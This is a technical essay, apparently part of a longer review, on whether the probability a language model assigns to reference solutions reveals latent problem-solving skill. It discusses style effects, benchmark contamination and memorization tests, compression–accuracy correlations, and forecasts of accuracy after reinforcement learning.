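Worked examples in the prompt can reduce the effect of style without changing the reference. The researcher puts a few other solutions by the same author, each with its problem, before the target problem and scores the reference again. If the log-probability rises from −140 to −100 nats, the examples account for 40 nats, and most of that gain likely comes from showing the author's format, wording and usual amount of detail. The examples should cover other topics, because a similar problem could reveal the method. The new score applies to the model with the examples in its prompt, so the researcher should also measure the success rate with that prompt.

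The remaining 100 nats may still include a good deal of style, because examples in a prompt can have much less effect than training on them, at least on accuracy. In tests by Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B had a pass@1 of 5.38% with 20 QwQ traces in its prompt and 17.10% after fine-tuning on 20 such traces.

A wrong solution in the same style provides a baseline that examples and rewriting lack. Suppose a model assigns a log-probability of −140 nats to a correct 200-token human solution and −60 to a correct model-written solution of the same length. If a wrong solution by the same person, with the same length and level of detail, gets −138 nats, most of the 80-nat gap probably comes from the way that person writes, rather than from the solution being beyond the model. The wrong solution also scores slightly higher than the correct one, but 2 nats is a small difference between two texts that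 share only a style.

This baseline extends the near-copy comparison from the decisive step to the whole solution. The wrong solution must be a plausible attempt, since any correct solution would look good next to nonsense. Exam answers are a good source, and RealMath-Eval has sixteen students' answers to each problem, with a wide range of marks. But students write in different styles, so a researcher would have to pair right and wrong answers with similar styles or rewrite both in the same style.

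Several pairs are necessary because one author's wording still varies. If this variation changes the log-probability difference between a right and a wrong solution by about 10 nats from pair to pair, one pair isn't enough to detect a 2-nat preference. Averaging over 100 independent pairs reduces the standard error to 1 nat, which is just enough to detect it. That many pairs will usually have to come from many different problems, so the result measures the model's average preference across those problems, not its chance of solving any particular one.

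## Can a high score come from memorization?

Training a model on a text makes that text more probable under the model. Solutions to well-known mathematics problems appear on many websites, so a model may have been trained on the reference solution, perhaps many times. Researchers call a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) contaminated when its problems or their solutions are in the model's training data.

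Even faint recall can raise the score a lot. Suppose earlier exposure lowers the perplexity of a 200-token solution from 1.3 to 1.2. The solution's log-probability then rises by 16 nats, from −52.5 to −36.5. Sampling would not reveal the recall, because the model would still write out the solution with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁶. Yet the 16-nat rise is more than twice the 6.4-nat gap between a model that usually succeeds and one that almost never does.

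The probability a model assigns to a reference solution is a lower bound on its chance of solving the problem, even if it memorized that solution. If a memorized solution has a probability of 0.2, the model solves that problem in at least a fifth of its attempts. But this is weak evidence that the model could solve a similar problem whose solution wasn't in its training data, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know.

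### Models contaminated on purpose

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. The loss on those solutions fell as the number of copies rose. They estimate that a single copy brought almost every model's loss below what unlimited training on clean text would reach. Accuracy stayed near its starting level with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. The log-probability of the solutions therefore rose with contamination well before the models could recite any of them.

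The gains in accuracy did not carry over when Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Accuracy on these altered problems was at most 0.04%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, probably because sampling one wrong token can stop a model from reciting the rest of a solution. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and without contamination the models could solve almost none of the problems, so the experiment can't show how memory and skill combine in a model that has both.

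Fine-tuning on the separate MATH training problems raised the loss on the test solutions for models whose earlier training data contained more than ten copies of those solutions. In 14 of 17 conditions, fine-tuning also lowered the loss on problems with altered numbers. The models were forgetting the memorized solutions while getting better at predicting new ones, so a researcher who compared scores before and after fine-tuning on only the contaminated references would have concluded that the models were getting worse.

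### When is a score too high to be skill?

A single score can't separate recall from skill, because an easy solution is likely even under a model that has never seen it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare the text with similar texts that the model cannot have seen. If $s$ is the score of the text in question and $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the scores of the unseen texts, they compute

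$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s_i\ge s\}}{N+1}.$$

A reference that scores higher than each of 99 unseen solutions has $\hat p=0.01$. If exposure is the only systematic difference between the reference and those solutions, a reference the model had not seen would rank first only 1% of the time. Skill also raises the scores of the unseen solutions, so it can't explain the gap.

Their results show why the comparison is necessary. When they gave a 32-billion-parameter model the start of a Wikipedia passage, it reproduced the next ten tokens about a quarter as often for unseen articles as for articles in its training data. About a quarter of the apparent recall was therefore ordinary predictability. For 50-token book passages under Llama 3.1 70B, even a probability of 10⁻²⁷ could be too high for an unseen text. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.5, so a text can show clear signs of memorization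 even if it is too improbable to ever be sampled in practice. Worked algebra is more predictable than most prose, so a mathematical solution would probably need a higher probability to count as evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues add that a text that fails the test may still be memorized.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a different likelihood test, which divides a passage's probability after its original opening by its average probability after other openings from the training data. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier methods had labelled as memorized failed this test, because they were likely after many openings. The ratio can identify stock phrases but is less useful for worked solutions. A model that can solve a problem will also assign the solution a much higher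 probability after that problem than after others, whether or not it was trained on that solution.

According to *Excess Separability* (2026), likelihood tests for whether a text was in the pretraining data perform close to chance when the seen and unseen texts are comparable, so they are unreliable for individual texts. Averaging over many problems can still reveal a difference too small to detect in one solution.

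### Comparing old problems with new ones

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions, has separate training and test sets. The technical report *Skywork* (2023), which introduced a language model of the same name, compares fourteen models' losses on both sets and on similar problems generated by GPT-4. Each loss covers the question and the answer together. These are four of the models:

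| Model | Training set | Test set | GPT-4 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

The models use different tokenizers, so the informative comparisons are within each row. Qwen-14B's loss is much lower on the training set than on the test set, which suggests that its training data included the training-set problems or close copies of them. Training on that set is legitimate, but a reference solution taken from it would get a misleadingly high score.

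A lower loss on the test set than on the GPT-4 set might mean that the test set leaked into the training data. Style could explain Qwen-14B's difference of only 0.11, because a model trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions may predict similar solutions better than it predicts GPT-4's. Aquila2-34B's difference of 0.51 is harder to explain by style.

Equal losses don't rule out practice on similar problems. *Skywork* describes an experiment in which an early version of the model went from 6.9% to 40.7% accuracy on GSM8K after training on a billion tokens of material close to the tests. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes seeing the test problems from seeing thousands of problems like them, which can reduce a reasoning task to recognizing a familiar pattern. Whether the result counts as memory or skill depends partly on how those terms are defined.

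*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that assign GSM8K a higher probability also do worse on new problems. It used GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems written by people and matched to GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set was no harder. Some models still scored up to 8% lower on it, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

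Zhang, Da and colleagues then measured each model's log-likelihood per character on the GSM8K test set. This likelihood had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in accuracy (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract instead gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the relationship considerably stronger. If 0.36 is the rank correlation, as the body of the paper reports, one ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other.

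The relationship is loose. Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest likelihood and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their drops in accuracy were similar. One model trained by reinforcement learning had a large drop but a fairly low likelihood. The Llemma models had high likelihoods and almost no drop, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K examples. Likelihood on a public test set is therefore a poor guide to how much a given model's accuracy depends on having seen the test.

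### Qwen2.5 and truncated problems

Contamination matters for RLVR because many experiments use Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and public mathematics benchmarks. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and had them continue the text with the most likely token at each step. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Neither model reproduced the rest of any problem in a newer set from 2025.

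Qwen2.5-Math-7B also reached the correct answer for 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for the Llama model. It may have memorized only the questions, filled in the missing text, and then solved the problems in the ordinary way. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and then worked through it.

Some completions are also easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested seven models on 60 recent competition problems that most of them could not have seen. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models completed the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, often because only a stock request such as "Find m+n" remained. Given the first 60%, they completed none exactly, so guessing is unlikely to explain the 54.6%.

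The test can also miss contamination. Two models that DeepSeek trained from Qwen2.5-Math models showed almost no recall specific to them, and Anand cites evidence that brief reinforcement learning can hide contamination from detectors. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that the advantage from leaked problems almost disappeared after further pretraining on fresh text, but returned after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A clean result for one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

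Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that memorization explains why rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its accuracy on MATH500. Part of the gain came from format, since the model had done much better before training when they left out the official chat template. They attribute the rest to the training algorithm's limit on each update, which keeps a token's new probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. In their analysis, random rewards push a token up if it falls below this range and down if it rises above it. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so random rewards can only push it up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever is already likely, including memorized answers.

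To test this on problems that could not have leaked, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions. Training with correct rewards steadily improved results on these problems, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. The researchers conclude that strong mathematical ability can't explain the gains on MATH500. That conclusion seems too firm, because novelty is not the only difference between long decimal calculations and competition problems, and the training used a graded reward instead of a right-or-wrong one. The argument about updates also applies to tokens that are likely because the model has learned a method well.

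Contamination could still distort the debate over whether RLVR teaches new abilities. A base model that has memorized a benchmark may assign high probabilities to its reference solutions and solve the benchmark's problems when given many attempts, even if it would fail on similar new ones. Reinforcement learning would then seem only to make an existing skill more reliable, even though the base model had mostly memorized the answers.

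### What can controls rule out?

Problems written after a model's training data was collected are the most direct control. They must match the older problems in difficulty and style, and there may be few of them. The AIME, for example, has only 30 new problems a year. A new problem may also resemble an old one. Anand notes that similar versions of several 2025 AIME problems were online before the contest.

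Rewording a problem or its reference removes the exact text, but a model may have memorized the method or the answer as well as the words. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models on leaked test problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. They estimate that comparing the original with a paraphrase would miss 76% of the effect (uncertainty range 50% to 113%). The small models that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained gained nothing on reworded problems, so how much memorization helps on reworded problems seems to depend on the model and its training. Style also affects log-probabilities and can make a paraphrase less likely even if the model never saw the original.

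Changing the numbers in a problem changes the answer but not the method. For example, the original problem might ask for the full price of a jacket that costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount, with the reference solution 80 / 0.8. If the jacket instead costs 90 dollars after a 25% discount, the solution is 90 / 0.75. If the model gives 80 / 0.8 a much higher probability after the original problem than it gives 90 / 0.75 after the altered one, it may have memorized the original solution. The arithmetic in the two problems must be about equally hard, and the model may still remember the method from the original. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) changes the numbers and also requires the model to answer without written working. A model might answer the original correctly from memory or by calculating internally, but only internal calculation would help with the altered version.

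*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses another control, which compares a text's average log-likelihood on its own with its average log-likelihood after other examples from the same benchmark. The examples should raise the log-likelihood more if the model was not trained on the benchmark. But they may also raise it only a little if the model was trained on text in the benchmark's style and never on that particular text.

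### Having the memory and the skill

Evidence of memorization doesn't show that a model lacks the skill. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues also suspect that the strongest models had seen GSM8K and could solve new problems anyway. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and they doubt that its developers kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone.

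Suppose two models each assign a log-probability of −20 nats to a reference solution and −60 nats to the solution of the same problem with different numbers. The 40-nat difference suggests that both have memorized the original. If the first model solves the altered problem in seven attempts out of ten and the second never does in a hundred, only the first has shown that it can use the method on new numbers. The log-probabilities don't distinguish the two models, so a researcher who suspects contamination needs to sample attempts at the altered problem as well as score its solution.

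## Do models with better scores solve more problems?

Reference solutions' scores can be a good guide on average even when they are a poor guide to a single problem, because chance effects of wording and recall may cancel out over many texts. How much they cancel depends on whether a researcher compares scores for the same solutions under several models, for solutions to different problems under one model, or for the same solutions at different stages of one model's training.

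A rough calculation shows why this matters. Let $s_{mi}$ be the log-probability per byte that model $m$ gives to solution $i$, and split it into

$$s_{mi}=a_m+b_i+e_{mi}.$$

Here $a_m$ is how well the model predicts such solutions in general, and $b_i$ is how predictable solution $i$ is for every model because of its wording, detail and difficulty. The remainder, $e_{mi}$, is peculiar to that model and that solution. If two models score the same $n$ solutions, their averages differ by

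$$\bar s_m-\bar s_{m'}=a_m-a_{m'}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_{mi}-e_{m'i}).$$

The $b_i$ cancel, and if the remainders are independent, the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Comparing two problems under one model instead leaves $b_i-b_j$ in the result, and averaging does not remove it.

The total log-probability of a reference is $\log M+\log r$, where $M$ is the correct mass and $r$ is the reference's share of it. Variation in $r$ can make this score a poor guide to $M$. For example, if $\log M$ has a standard deviation of 2 nats over a set of problems, $\log r$ has one of 20 nats, and the two are independent, then the correlation between the score and $\log M$ is $2/\sqrt{2^2+20^2}$, or about 0.10. Using more problems makes the estimate of this correlation more precise but doesn't raise the correlation itself.

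### Different models, same text

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured the bits per character of 31 open base models on large collections of recent text and compared the results with accuracy on twelve tests. Bits per character works like bits per byte. They used web pages for the tests of knowledge and common sense, Python code from GitHub for programming, and research papers for mathematics, with roughly 100 to 130 million characters of each. Across the 19 general-purpose models, the only ones that took all twelve tests, average accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 with average bits per character, and a straight line through the points had a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was around −0.95.

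That is a strong relationship for models from different companies, with different tokenizers and training data. It is strong enough to separate a model that scores 40% from one that scores 60%, but not two models that are 2 points apart. However, the scored text was ordinary writing and code, not solutions to the test problems. The correlation was also significantly weaker when Huang and colleagues paired the mathematics tests with web pages, or the knowledge tests with code. Reference solutions might work even better than research papers because they are closer to the task, but this experiment did not test them.

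The mathematics result also leaves out the three Qwen models. Huang and colleagues found that these models gave abnormally high probabilities to the least probable 20% of tokens in each test problem, which suggests that the problems were in their training data. All three solved more problems than the line predicted. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it means the published correlation covers only models that passed a contamination check. At least the contamination seems to have distorted the accuracy figures and not the scores, since the scored papers were too recent for the models to have trained on.

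A reliable score took a lot of text. On web pages, the correlation grew stronger as the sample grew and levelled off at about 3 million characters. The 30 reference solutions to one year's AIME, at 700 characters each, come to 21,000 characters, less than half the smallest sample tested. Solutions may need fewer characters than web pages do, but a ranking of models based on these 30 is likely to be noisy.

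Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the programming comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. They thought the problem lay largely in the tests. Some base models wrote their code in a form that the testing software couldn't extract, or filled it with placeholders, while others had trained on instruction data that inflated their results. So the researchers briefly trained every model on 4,995 examples of the expected format, stopping once fewer than 1% of its answers were empty. On one test, this reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to one.

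After this training, Xuyang and colleagues compared the models on a wider set of programming tasks and languages, and measured their bits per character on 3,900 files of recent GitHub code. Bits per character now had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the combined test result. In a logarithmic relationship like this, a given drop in bits per character multiplies the test result by a fixed factor. If a drop of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.25, a weak model goes from 20% to 25% and a strong one from 60% to 75%. The fit was worse for single tasks, poor for the database language SQL, and absent for one test that covers many languages. They say the fit is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's ability from its bits per character.

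Two CodeLlama models at first did worse on the tests than their scores suggested, but they moved toward the curve after learning the format. Their scores seem to have reflected a latent skill that their own answers didn't show. This is weak evidence, though, because Xuyang and colleagues fitted the curve to the results from after the format training, so those results were likely to lie closer to it. They also chose a logarithmic curve after comparing how well different curves fitted.

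### Worked solutions under four Llama models

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, did score worked solutions, as a control in a paper about visualizing how models reason. They had Llama-3.1-70B write reasoning traces for multiple-choice algebra problems from a set called AQuA. They then scored the same traces under that model and three smaller ones from the Llama 3 family, all tuned to follow instructions. The accuracies in this table come from each model's own attempts at 50 problems:

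| Model | Accuracy | Perplexity of correct traces | Perplexity of wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15.8% | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| 3B | 42.0% | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| 8B | 53.2% | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 70B | 84.4% | 1.56 | 1.42 |

Another table in the paper gives accuracies of 26%, 46%, 60% and 72%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the order is the same.

Zhou and colleagues stress how narrow the range of perplexity is. It looks narrow partly because perplexity is measured per token. The difference between 1.68 for the 1B model and 1.56 for the 70B model is 0.074 nats per token, or 30 nats over a 400-token trace, so the 70B model is roughly 10¹³ times as likely to write such a trace. But perplexity also ranks the two smallest models in the wrong order. The 1B model does worse than random guessing among five options, yet it has a lower perplexity on the correct traces than the 3B model, which solves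 42% of the problems.

Only the 1B model gives the wrong traces a higher perplexity than the correct ones. Ranking the four models by how much higher their perplexity is on wrong traces than on correct ones would exactly reverse their ranking by accuracy. This can happen when a researcher compares right and wrong solutions without matching them first. The wrong traces here are not near copies of the correct ones with one step changed, so they may be longer or belong to different problems. The 70B model also produced the wrong traces itself, so it naturally gives them a high probability, and the 8B model may do the same if it has similar tendencies.

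The choice of models may partly explain why the correlation is −0.93 in one study and the ranking so unreliable in another. Huang and colleagues used only base models because they think tuned models no longer predict arbitrary text well. They also left out models too weak to do the tests, and warn that their finding may not hold for abilities that have not yet appeared, as is the case for the 1B model on algebra. Four models are also too few to establish a correlation either way. The safest reading is that average likelihood tracks broad differences in training, but only weakly when the traces are full of routine tokens.

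### Different problems, one model

Studies of a single model mostly score text other than reference solutions. In the table's 70B row, for example, the model scored traces it had written itself. Its wrong traces had a perplexity of 1.42 and its correct ones 1.56, so on average it was more confident when it was wrong. But when Cui and colleagues changed the worked examples in a model's prompt, lower perplexity in the model's output went with higher accuracy. A model's greater confidence in its own output can apparently accompany either higher or lower accuracy, depending on what else changes.

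Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to judge whether an attempt was correct. Its inputs came from the perplexity of each option in a short list of possible answers, measured after each step of the model's reasoning. When they trained and tested it on the same set of questions, it raised accuracy by 6 points on one set and by 1 point or less on three others. These perplexities therefore contain some information, but usually not much that helps to choose an answer.

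One negative result comes from testing how well models predict the text of the problem itself. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that require combining two facts, such as which room a person is in and what that room's floor is made of. They kept the facts the same and padded the text around them from about 250 tokens to 3,000. Average accuracy over five models fell from 92% to 68%. Four of the models also had to continue the same texts without the question, and they predicted the next word correctly more often as the texts got longer. The correlation between next-word accuracy and reasoning accuracy was −0.95.

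Judging by its p-value of 0.01, this correlation seems to rest on about five points, one for each length. The measure is also cruder than a log-probability, because a guess counts only if it matches the next word exactly. The correlation is negative because a longer text gives the model more context for predicting the next word, but also more irrelevant material to search for the two facts. The models stayed the same, and the problems didn't become harder to reason about. Much the same could happen with solutions, since a long, repetitive one may be easy to predict even though its problem is hard.

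Levy and colleagues conclude that neither next-word accuracy nor perplexity can replace a test of the task itself on long inputs. They did not score reference solutions, so their result does not settle whether those scores predict success. A direct comparison would measure one model's success rate on each of a varied set of problems, along with the score it gives each reference solution. None of these experiments does all of this. The calculation at the start of this section gives some reason to expect a weak relationship between score and success rate, especially with one human-written reference per problem.

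### Forecasting a larger model's accuracy

Training a large model is expensive, so developers would like to choose its training data by experimenting on small models. But small models solve too few hard problems for their accuracy to be informative. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 was erratic during training and tended to fall slightly, while larger models trained on the same data steadily improved. Their method, rBridge, replaces the small model's accuracy with its score on reference solutions.

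The references are reasoning traces by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each test problem, GPT-4o writes its reasoning and its final answer separately, always choosing the most likely token, and rBridge keeps only the reasoning. The small model scores this text, and each token receives a weight:

$$\text{score}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,(-\log q_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{g_t-g_{\min}}{g_{\max}-g_{\min}}.$$

Here $q_t$ is the small model's probability for the token and $g_t$ is GPT-4o's. Where the two tokenizers split the text differently, rBridge assigns GPT-4o's probabilities to single letters and averages them over each of the small model's tokens. The token with the lowest GPT-4o probability gets a weight of 0 and the one with the highest gets a weight of 1. The idea is that GPT-4o gives lower probabilities to line breaks, numbering and phrasing than to the mathematics. A decisive step would count for little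 if GPT-4o also gave it a low probability.

In the main experiment, Koh and colleagues scored the 1B model at 15 points in its training, from 250 billion tokens to 3,750 billion. They used each score to predict the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model that had trained on the same amount of the same data. They fitted one of four simple curves, and report R², the share of the variation in the larger model's accuracy that the curve accounts for:

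| Test | 1B model's own accuracy | Score on the test's own answers | Score on GPT-4o traces | Same, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.402 | 0.853 | 0.947 | 0.944 |
| MATH500 | 0.127 | 0.861 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.200 | 0.166 | 0.950 | 0.969 |
| MMLU Pro (science) | 0.167 | 0.207 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.666 | 0.139 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.260 | 0.685 | 0.655 | 0.652 |
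| Average | 0.304 | 0.485 | 0.867 | 0.874 |

Nearly all of the GPT-4o traces' large average advantage over the tests' own answers comes from three multiple-choice tests. GSM8K and MATH500 supply written solutions, and scoring those already worked well, with almost no difference from the traces on MATH500. On programming, the test's own answers did slightly better than the traces. So having some worked reasoning to score may matter most. The weights add much of the method's complexity but raise the average R² by only 0.007.

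The style of the references still affected how well scores predicted accuracy. An earlier set for MATH500 included phrases such as "Final Answer:" and "I hope it is correct", which rarely occur in ordinary text, and it gave worse predictions than the bare reasoning did. Koh and colleagues did not filter out traces in which GPT-4o got the answer wrong, and say that filtering made little difference in preliminary tests. Correctness may matter less here than a general resemblance to worked mathematics. That would be fine for forecasting average accuracy, but a problem for anyone who wants the score to reflect a particular idea in the solution.

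A high R² is also easy to get in an experiment like this, because the small model's score and the large model's accuracy both improve as training goes on. Any quantity that changes steadily during training would correlate with that accuracy. The number of training tokens might do nearly as well, but it isn't among the six alternatives that Koh and colleagues tested. The reported R² was also calculated on the same points used to fit the curve. On points left out of the fit, the weighted score had an average error of 1.4 percentage points.

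Two other experiments avoid this problem by changing the training data. The first used models with fewer than 100 million parameters to predict how 25 data sets would rank as training data for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The weighted score ordered 80.8% of the 300 possible pairs correctly, and matched the accuracy of the best older measure with about a hundredth of the compute. The tests were multiple-choice science and common-sense questions, because a model of that size is too weak for MATH500.

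In the second, Koh and colleagues applied the curves they had fitted on one data set to another, to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model. The errors were below 1.5 points on four tests and 9.7 points on the fifth. The method also correctly predicted, on all five tests, which data set would give the better model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only two data sets to choose between. On MATH500, the two models solved 14 and 18 of the 500 problems (2.8% and 3.6%), a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

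Still, rBridge is good evidence that a score on worked solutions can improve in an orderly way while the same model's accuracy shows only noise. That makes the score attractive for problems a model never solves. But rBridge predicts the accuracy of another model, with at least seven times as many parameters. The experiments do not test whether the 1B model would have solved more problems with a thousand attempts, so they don't show that it had any latent skill. Koh and colleagues also haven't tried the method with the long traces of current reasoning models.

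### Forecasting the result of reinforcement learning

A closer test of latent skill is whether the score before reinforcement learning predicts accuracy after it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 models on worked solutions from stronger models, varying the number of solutions, their length and how often the training repeated them. Then they applied RLVR and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The project used more than a million GPU hours.

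The most accurate model after fine-tuning is not always the best after reinforcement learning, although developers commonly assume it will be. For one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy after fine-tuning accounted for only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. Repeated training on the same solutions was one cause. A Mistral model's accuracy after fine-tuning kept rising through four passes over them, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. For a Qwen3 model, repeated fine-tuning raised accuracy before reinforcement learning but lowered it afterward. Training on the shortest solutions also raised accuracy quickly, but reinforcement learning then improved it less.

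Kang and colleagues therefore tried two other predictors, pass@k with a large k and the loss on held-out worked solutions. This loss is the per-token score of reference solutions with its sign reversed. As fine-tuning repeated the same data, accuracy kept rising, but so did the held-out loss, eventually steeply, so the models solved more problems while assigning lower probability to the reference solutions. Models with a higher loss then tended to gain less from reinforcement learning. The paper's practical advice, to discard models with both lower accuracy and higher loss, confirms this direction, although one sentence in its introduction could suggest the opposite.

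A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose ten problems each depend on one decisive token, and every other token in the solution is certain. After two passes, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.45 on all ten problems, so pass@1 is 45% and the average loss is 0.80 nats per problem. After eight passes, it gives the right token a probability of 0.98 on six problems and 0.001 on the other four. Pass@1 has risen to 59%, and the average loss has also risen, to 2.8 nats.

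If reinforcement learning draws eight attempts per problem, the first version has a 99% chance of solving each problem at least once, so training has successes to reinforce on all ten. The second version will almost never solve four of them, and its accuracy will tend to stall near 60%. Its higher loss comes from those four problems, as would the later gains. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence when they fine-tuned a Llama model. It fits the theory of coverage better than the idea that likelihood measures current accuracy.

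These predictors reportedly improved both R² and rank correlation by up to 0.5 compared with using accuracy before reinforcement learning, though typical improvements were smaller. If this result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that the probability of reference solutions carries information about skill that single attempts miss, since it predicts what a model will be able to do after further training.

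The experimental design strongly favors the score. In the experiments that varied repetition, every model compared came from the same base model and had trained on solutions from the same source, so much of the effect of style cancels out. One could not use the loss in the same way to compare a Mistral model with a Qwen3 model, because their tokenizers and responses to fine-tuning differ. The practical rule lets a developer reject a model that is worse on both measures, but repeated fine-tuning produces models with higher accuracy and higher loss, and for those the developer needs a fitted formula to decide which measure should take priority. The result also does not identify which problems a model will learn to solve, because the outcome is average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

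### Which comparisons can a researcher rely on?

The evidence supports ranking base models by their average score on a large body of relevant text when the models' abilities differ widely. It also supports using the loss on held-out solutions to help choose among fine-tuned versions of one model. There is almost no support for ranking individual problems by the scores of their solutions.

A change in score during training also doesn't reliably show how current accuracy has changed. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose while held-out solutions became less likely. When Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human solutions, accuracy collapsed while those solutions almost certainly became more likely. Because the score was misleading in opposite directions in these two cases, a simple correction to it would not fix both.

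The missing experiment on individual problems would take fairly little compute with a small model. One could take 200 problems that the model fails to solve in 64 attempts, score several references for each, and then sample 10,000 more attempts per problem. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, that is 2 billion tokens. A success chance of one in a thousand would yield about ten successes, enough to distinguish such a problem from one the model practically never solves. If the scores were unrelated to the success rates, chance correlations would typically be around 0.07, so a true correlation of 0.2 would probably be detectable. The scores would also need to predict success better than a simple difficulty rating, such as how often other models solve each problem. Otherwise a good score might mean only that the problem is easy for models in general.

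## Are the solutions written after reinforcement learning already likely under the base model?

A model trained with RLVR normally shares its base model's tokenizer and much of its style, so the base model can score the trained model's solutions with fewer complications than human-written ones. Yue and colleagues used this kind of scoring to support their claim that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability.

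### The perplexity test

The researchers picked two problems at random from the 2024 AIME. For each problem, they collected 16 responses from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, 16 from a version of it trained with RLVR, and eight from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They measured the perplexity of the responses under the base model. The trained model's perplexities roughly matched the lower part of the base model's own range, so its responses were at least as predictable under the base model as much of what the base model wrote itself. The paper draws no conclusion from the o1 responses.

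Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model is highly likely to generate the trained model's responses, and that its sampling distribution already contains every reasoning path the trained model uses. In the slides for a later conference talk, they add a more modest observation, that the trained model's responses are unsurprising under the base model. The perplexities support that observation, at least for two problems. The larger conclusion needs more evidence, especially since the test, as they describe it, pools correct and incorrect responses.

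The paper's evidence from repeated attempts is much broader than the perplexity test and does not depend on it. It includes the 2024 AIME comparison described at the start and a similar one on programming problems. In a list covering about 50 of the programming problems, both models solved 19, only the starting model solved four, and only the trained model solved one. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. These results bear directly on what the base model can solve.

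### Can a predictable text be out of reach?

A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a log-probability of −182 nats, or a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹, so the model would not produce it in any realistic number of attempts.

The base model's own responses each have a probability of around 10⁻⁷⁹, about as low as that of a response written after reinforcement learning. The low probability of one response is therefore no evidence that the base model can't produce the same reasoning. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all responses that use that reasoning, and a response's perplexity doesn't give that total, even when it matches the perplexity of the base model's own responses.

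Suppose a model writes sequences of 1,000 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 0.9 each time. Its sequences typically contain about 900 heads and have a perplexity of 1.38. A second model always writes 910 heads followed by 90 tails. This sequence has a perplexity of 1.35 under the first model, well within the range of that model's own samples, but the first model would produce it only about once in 10¹³² attempts. The two kinds of sequence are about equally predictable flip by flip, but they differ in the order of the flips, which is the property of interest here. In mathematics, the property of interest is whether the reasoning works.

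Averaging over tokens can also hide decisive steps, as in the earlier examples. The base model could give two necessary tokens in the trained model's 1,000-token solution a probability of only 0.001 each, and the solution could still have a lower perplexity than the base model's own responses.

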